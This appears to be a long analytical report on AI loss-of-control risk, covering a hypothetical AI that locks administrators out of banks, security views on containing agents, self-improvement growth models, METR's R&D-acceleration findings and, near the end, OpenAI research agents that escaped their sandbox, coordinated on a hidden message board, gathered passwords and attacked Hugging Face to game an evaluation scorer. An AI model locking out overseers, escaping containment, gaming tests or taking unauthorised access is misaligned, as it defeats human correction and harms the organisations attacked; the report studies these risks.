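A fault like the bank's could paralyse a country only if many sectors used the same product. The Sociable recounts how a coding error in a single product from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports, health care and major news networks in 2024. An AI product could cause similar disruption if all its copies received the same faulty update. Copies that learned separately at each organisation would be more likely to fail at different times and in different ways.

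CyberChain Reaction also assumes that administrators have no independent way in, which is harder to believe on a national scale. An organisation could break the lockout with one account or power switch outside the AI's authority, so the scenario requires nearly all the important organisations to lack one. A company that wanted perfect security might delete every spare administrator account as a weakness, perhaps on the AI's advice, but it would be surprising if banks, hospitals, ports and ministries all did so.

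The most technically demanding assumption is that the AI survives removal. The most capable current models run on large numbers of chips in datacentres, and a device's firmware has no room for one. A small component could survive in firmware, or be reinstalled from a backup, and keep enforcing the last restrictions it received. Engineers would then face software that was hard to remove but no longer adapted to what they did. Removing it from thousands of organisations could still take a long time, especially if the restrictions also blocked access to the records engineers needed.

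If the last two assumptions fail, the result is a severe outage that affects several sectors but that operators can end. This milder version is considerably more plausible than the full scenario, and it could still do great damage.

### How much self-improvement the story needs

No step in CyberChain Reaction requires the AI to make itself more capable. The AI does reallocate a resource by taking access away from administrators, but it uses permissions it already has.

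Self-improvement could help explain why the AI serves its users well until 2027 and obstructs them in 2028. Its developers might have caused the change with an update or a stricter target. The AI might also have changed by learning from its own results, as the fraud-blocking AI did when it began to block 60% of repeated attempts. That adjustment turned a limited error into a growing one. It did not make the AI more intelligent, and arguably made it worse at its job. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of learning among the reasons people's understanding of a system can become wrong, but they exclude systems that repeatedly improve themselves from their analysis.

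Greater capability would matter more at the end of the scenario, when an AI that could improve its own methods might stay ahead of the engineers trying to remove it. Preventing self-improvement would make that outcome less likely, but the AI could still lock out its supervisors, because that requires only the power to suspend their accounts.

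## The view that these are security failures which known methods can contain

The separate administrator account that would break the lockout in CyberChain Reaction is a standard computer security precaution. Many security specialists think equally ordinary precautions would also have prevented the escapes and attacks by AI agents in 2026. If they are right, people lose control of AI systems mostly for the same reasons they lose control of other software, and banks and agencies can protect themselves with much the same methods.

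Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty testing environments, which companies could have avoided by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Thallam takes no position on whether the newest models are as dangerous as their developers warn, because the answer would not change what would make the world safer. One remedy would be for Congress to require companies to report such incidents.

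*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) presents the views of several practitioners. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the hacks seriously, but objects to the inference that an AI that can hack everything would control everything and kill everyone. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can monitor their agents, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. These controls make agents somewhat less capable and slower, a trade-off security teams routinely make.

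Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects Amodei's forecast of a botnet that takes over the internet. Martin calls it "not a credible warning" because Amodei does not explain how the botnet would break in, persist or escape law enforcement.

An Anthropic employee who had resigned over safety said that people could not unplug a leading model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replies that such models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in datacentres, so there is "zero chance" of Anthropic's best models running in the wild. Like Steinhardt's figures, this counts against an escape onto home computers, but much less against one into other datacentres. "Zero" is therefore too strong, but the argument narrows the search for an escaped model to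 companies that can see who is using their machines.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have developed the fullest version of this view. They set out their general position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than like a separate species. They present this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

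The incidents of 2026 tested this position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between two camps. Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, and expect worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Most security practitioners attribute the incidents to companies skipping basic precautions.

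Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI did not use them adequately. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. An agent does harm by some particular route, so they propose identifying the routes and defending against each one. They consider cyberattack the most urgent, because agents can carry one out on their own, and think biological weapons and military AI need separate defences.

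People who hold this view therefore expect an extra dollar to do more good in AI control than in alignment. AI control applies security methods to agents, limiting and monitoring what they can do, whatever their aims. Companies have neglected it even though techniques exist. For a bank, control also covers pure malfunctions. A rule that no agent can send more than a fixed sum without a person's approval works equally well against a system with the wrong aim and one that has failed.

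Finally, Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to the continuity hypothesis, the idea that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. They think the incidents support it, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and because the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. This suggests that minor failures at banks would alert people well before an AI could stop a national payment system.

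*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that a generally intelligent agent would notice when its plan had become absurd, whereas a language model only extends the plan it has, so the incidents show the limits of AI's generality. That may be true, but it gives a bank little reassurance, because an agent that cannot question a bad plan may carry it out to the end.

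### What Kapoor and Narayanan got wrong, and where they differ from practitioners

Kapoor and Narayanan list three mistakes in their original essay. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test a model, before wide release. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

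The most serious flaw in the original position is its misplaced confidence in companies. If companies reliably took precautions voluntarily, there would be little need for strong policy. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies organise themselves. They see such standards as an important way to slow the companies down.

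They also disagree with practitioners who think the problem is already solved. They think controlling agents takes more than applying 30-year-old security methods to a new field, and that today's methods will not be enough for more capable agents. They call for research into better controls, for tools that make existing research usable, and for changes within companies to ensure staff use those tools. They are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with agents' capabilities. They are less sure about defence against cyberattacks in general, where better agents might give attackers the advantage.

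These revisions partly answer *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique which argues that gradual effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies or controllable without technical breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan now agree that control needs new research. Whether that research would count as a breakthrough depends partly on how the word is defined, but a bank deciding this year how much authority to give an agent cannot rely on the results.

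### How hard it would be to black out a country

Another argument for this view is that a catastrophic attack takes far more than the ability to break into computers. The best evidence concerns the power grid. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in July 2026, considers attackers who use AI to cause $100 billion of damage.

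Van der Merwe first works out that so much damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Van der Merwe then examines two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading failure and keep the power from coming back.

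On both routes, operational capacity appears to be the constraint that would still stop attackers who had solved every other problem. They would have to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Neither route is blocked by just one technical obstacle that a clever AI could remove.

A rough calculation supports the figure of 10,000. According to the Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)*, that attack cut off about 230,000 customers for around six hours, or a quarter of a day. The ratio is

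(100,000,000 × 7) / (230,000 × 0.25) ≈ 12,000.

A customer is often a whole household, so the ratio in people would be somewhat lower. The cost per person is also uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid* summarises an earlier scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, in which 93 million people lose power and the damage is $243 billion. That is about $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in the GovAI study. At $2,600 per person, cutting power to 38 million people would be enough to cause $100 billion in damage, but a week without power for that many people would still be thousands of times more disruption than Ukraine suffered.

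Other evidence supports this view. Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025) also considers an attack on this scale extremely difficult. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that recent attacks on water systems changed the pressure in some towns and led to precautionary boil-water advisories, while an attack on a British power plant did not affect the wider supply.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* is more pessimistic, warning that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be a weapon comparable to nuclear arms. GovAI also sees a risk in that ability, but argues that an AI able to give it to less skilled attackers would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The ability to cause a $100 billion blackout is therefore a poor trigger for costly precautions. Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look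 easier and may make a better warning threshold.

### From human attackers to AI, and from electricity to banks

Operational capacity depends partly on skilled people, and AI may substitute for them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes skilled labour as the main limit on the number of cyberattacks, and says that frontier AI is helping to remove that limit. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and a company can start more copies of an agent much faster than a state can train hackers.

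More agents do not automatically make an attack reliable, though. Suppose an attack works only if it succeeds at all n targets, and its chance of success at each is p, independently of the others. The chance of complete success is then pⁿ. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Chance of success at each target | All of 5 targets | All of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
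| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

Real attackers could choose spare targets, and many targets might share a weakness, so the true chances would fall less steeply than the table shows. Even so, the table shows why the number of targets protects the grid against an attacker who is merely good. This protection could disappear quickly, because an AI that raised its success rate at each target from 90% to 99% would go from almost certain failure overall to a better than one in three chance of success.

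Deterrence carries over less well to AI systems. GovAI notes that the most capable states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but that fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back outside war. An AI system has no territory to lose, and the threat of being shut down might deter it only if it cares about that. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, suggests that a state could also cause an outage by accident if it had breached systems critical to food and water supplies and then lost control of an AI agent. People would already have done much of the difficult work, and the state's fear of retaliation would not stop the agent.

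The comparison between electricity and banks is weaker still, because power generation is spreading out while banks depend on a few shared payment systems. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, expects solar panels and batteries to multiply the targets that an attacker must disrupt. For banks, the column for five targets may fit better than the column for 100. Those few systems are presumably harder to break into, which lowers an attacker's chance at each.

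GovAI's own research also shows that the grid finding does not apply to computer networks in general. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study data-destroying worms. These malicious programs spread by themselves, so their makers do not have to coordinate hundreds of separate attacks. The main obstacle is a narrow one, developing exceptionally powerful tools for breaking into widely used software. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage, and that worst-case versions could plausibly have caused about $100 billion.

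In their survey, the median expert expected AI to give a quarter of moderately skilled hackers such tools by 2031, and the median forecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since shown much greater skill. The difficulty of carrying out an attack is therefore a strong reason to doubt a week-long national blackout but only a modest reason to doubt serious damage to banks' computers, and it offers no protection against a trusted AI that already runs the payment system.

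### Precautions that organisations do not use

The best reply to the security view is that the precautions work but people may not apply them. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to compromise several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Both sides can cite this case, because a standard precaution would have made the attack harder but the owners had not taken it.

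The effect of a precaution depends on how well it works and how many organisations use it. If it prevents a share e of incidents where it is in place, and a share a of equally exposed organisations use it, the share of incidents that remains is

1 − ae.

If a precaution stops 99% of incidents where it is used (e) and 80% of organisations use it (a), both invented figures, about 21% of incidents remain. Raising e to 99.9% only reduces this to about 20%, because nearly all the remaining incidents happen to organisations without the precaution. Raising a to 95% instead reduces it to 6%. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on getting companies to adopt what already exists. But if agents become capable enough that the precaution stops only half of incidents, 60% remain when 80% of organisations use it, and 50% remain even when all of them do.

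The record at AI companies gives little reason to assume that all of them use these known methods. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a few months, so the problem extends beyond one careless firm. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, blame competition for pushing AI into use too fast. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI admits in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

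Organisations might respond by giving AI less to do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which a more capable system exposes more of a firm's authority to misuse. If the firm's governance lags behind, the cost of securing the system can rise faster than the productivity it adds, and a sensible firm deploys less of it. But the model leaves out competition between firms, which pushes banks to deploy more.

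Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, raises a problem that wider use of today's precautions would not solve. AI companies quickly tightened their restrictions after the summer's incidents, but Verma argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This matters for the continuity hypothesis because the known cases cannot show that there were no others. The agents people caught were bad at hiding, but people are most likely to catch agents of that kind.

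Even the known cases took time to become public. According to Millar, Google announced in September that its models had hacked three companies in May. Google may have known earlier, and the delay may not have made the harm worse. In a bank, a similar delay could matter a great deal, because an agent that altered records for four months would also have corrupted every backup made in that time.

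## Would self-improvement outrun human control?

A fault that goes unnoticed for four months does more damage if the AI system has changed a lot in that time. People can keep control of a changing system as long as they test each version, understand what it does and correct it before the next one replaces it. Self-improvement could shorten the interval between versions until people have no time to do this. How likely that is depends on who decides what to improve, which differs among the three processes that the term "self-improvement" covers.

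In self-editing, an agent rewrites its own instructions, builds new tools or saves notes on what worked. The underlying model stays the same, which limits the gain, but the change can happen within minutes, inside a bank, without the developer's knowledge. In directed research, AI systems write code and run experiments for the next model, while people choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In a closed loop, which Good's intelligence explosion requires, AI systems make those decisions too. They train a successor and put it to work, and the successor repeats the process.

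Experts disagree about how directed research will develop, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET on a July 2025 workshop. Some think fully automated research is on its way and could impair people's ability to understand and control AI. Others see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both could be right at different times, since a company could move from directed research to a closed loop by handing decisions to AI one at a time.

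### When a closed loop speeds up

Forecasters use a simple growth model to ask whether a closed loop would accelerate or slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed. Let S be software capability, measured so that a doubling lets the same chips do twice as much research, and let E be the total research effort so far. The important number, r, is how many times S doubles when E doubles, so S grows in proportion to Eʳ. Because the AI does the research, effort per month is proportional to S.

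To double S, the AI must raise E by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. In the second case, the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

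| r | Each doubling takes | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months, which is impossible. r would have to fall as the software approached the limits of what the chips can do.

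Over a short period, the value of r matters less. Capability would grow about 31-fold in two years at r = 1.2, and still about 9-fold at r = 0.8. A bank or regulator that reviews its AI systems once a year could fall behind in either case. The length of the first doubling therefore matters as much for human control as whether r is above 1.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The research group Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, the second would take about 17 months at the bottom of that range and less than four at the top. The range is too wide to determine whether a closed loop would accelerate.

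The model itself is also open to objection, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A thousand researchers sharing one small datacentre would spend most of their time waiting. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments. With the chips fixed, doubling S would then raise effort by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4 times, and the time for each doubling would change by a factor of 2^(1/r − 0.5). At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, so the loop would slow down. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

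The objection is serious, although equal weights may overstate it. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Companies also keep buying chips, which the model leaves out.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about directed research at Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

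METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. The company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

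METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Several other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

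Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) The objection about computing for experiments therefore remains unresolved for anyone outside the company.

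Even so, the assessment is much stronger evidence than anything Anthropic had published before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate, in part because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. The later finding was also unexpected. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

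If r were above 1 in a closed loop, the pace would keep rising, which is the runaway pattern in the table. A doubled pace does not yet establish that pattern. METR's newest data made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump, but a lasting change could mean a steady rate twice the old one. Researchers would need to see the pace rise repeatedly before they could distinguish a runaway from a faster but steady rate.

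### How much faster are the researchers?

A company can progress twice as fast only if its researchers speed up by considerably more than that, for reasons Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better software and through more training computing. Suppose software adds s to the yearly growth rate and computing adds c. If the total doubles while c stays the same, software must add 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If computing used to add 50% to 100% as much as software, software research must now be moving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

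Software research needs computing for experiments as well as labour, because ideas have to be tested. If the two count equally, a two- to threefold improvement requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. At a factor of 10, it would be as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside the company. That would probably achieve more than hiring any number of people, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

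Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that employees voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra is also weaker than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour counted for 70% instead, it would need to be only 3.7 times faster, rather than 6.3, to speed up software research 2.5-fold.

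Thomas Kwa of METR reached a lower figure from earlier data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, while warning that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula implies that total output rose by

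8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

Kwa found that every standard formula gave a value above 2 if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling.

A reader of Kwa's note suggested that the rest of the job might be a strict bottleneck, so that extra code is useless without more of everything else. In that case, output could at most double, however fast coding became. A company with that problem would have little reason to write 8 times as much code, unless code had become so easy to produce that engineers no longer minded wasting it, which Anthropic's figures cannot rule out.

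### Tasks with checkable answers

METR also measures what public models can do by themselves, using a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then try each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length on that curve at which it succeeds half the time.

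A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take humans, not how long an agent can run by itself. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a contractor, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The leading public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

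Results were weaker where the work required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody has a similar way to mark choices of research direction. Epoch AI found the same pattern in an earlier analysis, with the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics.

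This imbalance matters for human control because designing evaluations is part of how people find out whether a new model is safe. AI may currently speed up building models more than checking them. However, one task at one organisation is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion, and models do help with checks that have a clear right answer.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated from its own researchers' work that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models.

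Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such internal data to argue against predictions based on METR's chart. At a success rate of 80%, extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that agents managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those they managed at Google. Naam concludes that real research is far messier than benchmarks. The gap is strong evidence against treating a horizon as a measure of what an agent can do at work, an interpretation METR also rejects. But OpenAI's own figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the gap does not show that progress is slow.

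How much a success rate of 46% limits a closed loop depends on whether the AI can recognise its failures. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed less than once in a thousand runs. If it could tell when it had failed and had three independent attempts, its chance on each task would be

1 − 0.54³ ≈ 84%,

and it would get through all ten about 18% of the time. An agent that mistakes failure for success gets no benefit from extra attempts.

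These limits are consistent with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic was not yet contributing much on its own to the most important parts of training. In 2026, AI makes human researchers much faster but cannot yet replace them.

### A threshold and a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the assessment was less certain in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

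In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic stated in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company was already past it.

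The speed-up is so uncertain that nobody can be sure whether it has passed 2, let alone when. The order of events is more informative about oversight. Outsiders learned in November how close the company had been in August, and by then the company was already working with newer models.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of their scenario. They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Before this update, even the author with the shortest timeline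 had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their forecast relies mainly on METR's estimate, so it is not independent evidence of acceleration. It also assumes that the remaining obstacles, including research judgment, will soon be overcome. Cotra gives a more extreme extrapolation, in which superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls it naive.

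### Who decides how much computing the research gets

In the growth model, effort is proportional to capability only if somebody or something puts every gain back into research. At AI companies, people still decide whether to do that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, stated in September that people set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". The automated researcher that the company hopes to build by March 2028 is also meant to work under human supervision.

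Omohundro's argument concerned a system that moves resources according to its own estimate of their value. A research agent at OpenAI is given a task and uses computing power to do it, and the company pays. Udinmwen reports that the bill can reach $23,000 a day for one researcher. The agent may choose which experiments to run, so it already makes small decisions about resources, but within a limit that people set and can lower. A faster pace of research therefore shows that people find it worthwhile to give AI more computing power, not that AI systems seek more or could keep it if people cut the budget. Research speed also doesn't show whether agents take resources that nobody gave them.

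However, human direction can weaken even if no one decides to give it up. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's account of its own research, AI could take over almost all the incremental work and leave people with a single-digit percentage of the decisions. If a team then produces ten times as many results and spends the same hours reviewing them, each result gets a tenth of the attention. People might approve every step but understand few of them. Outsiders know little about how these choices work in practice. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

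People who expect a misaligned AI to attack can reasonably infer from the acceleration that the skills it would need may arrive sooner than most people thought, particularly in programming and hacking, where answers are easy to check. The acceleration is not evidence of what the AI would aim to do. It does give them a reason to want Amodei's proposed speed limits early, because a limit is easier to impose while people still run the research.

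For those who worry about trusted systems, the pace creates a problem even if no closed loop ever appears. Suppose a bank takes nine months to test and approve a model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models can by then handle tasks

2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7 times as long.

The bank can use the old model while attackers and competitors use newer ones, or it can shorten the tests. The problem gets worse if the agent edits itself after approval. The bank can largely prevent this by locking the agent's instructions and testing every change, though the agent will then adapt more slowly.

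Kapoor and Narayanan can point out that people still direct the research and that AI remains weak at open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's summary, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' shortcomings on such tasks were no surprise. But the two are also confident that people will notice dangers and respond in time. That depends on people outside the companies learning about new capabilities soon after they appear, and most of the relevant evidence at Anthropic is still secret. Faster research could also produce better defences, as OpenAI hopes, if companies devote enough of it to them.

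## Do AI agents already take access and resources they were not given?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly used computers, accounts and websites without authorisation. By the end of 2025, the developers of one agent had caught it mining cryptocurrency on their machines. Most of the known cases happened during training or testing, often with some safeguards switched off, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often agents would do it in ordinary use.

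### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case began in May 2026, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on 12 May in an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents began to use the service as a message board, and two weeks later one of them reached the internet through it. By 4 July the agents were so active that the service went down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, erasing the messages, and restarted its evaluations without understanding what the agents had been doing.

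In an evaluation called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

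The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days. It also reports that the agents used four accounts on other public services without permission, including one for storage and one as a base for further activity.

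Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, 68 days after the first note and the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. One OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant it was. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

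OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls this the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". Other companies have had smaller incidents. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

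Most of the agents were trying to get a passing mark. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without completing the exercises. But they had read about ExploitGym online and expected an automated scorer to check the record of their work and reject codes obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version checked only the codes, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks without attacking anyone.

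Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents also rarely gave up, and the ones that worked longest tried increasingly risky methods.

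Under the agents' instructions, only the specified weakness would count. An agent that sought the mark by any route was therefore misaligned, because it had an aim that OpenAI did not intend, although that aim grew out of the task OpenAI had set. Some agents strayed further from their instructions by stopping work on their own exercises to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles the acquisition drive that Omohundro predicted, except that it served the group's success rather than the agent's own.

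Several agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. One agent that still had a large computing budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment until other agents persuaded it to. OpenAI had not asked for this cooperation and suspects that it carried over from training in which agents were supposed to work together. This cooperation is the best evidence in the case of an aim that did not come from the task.

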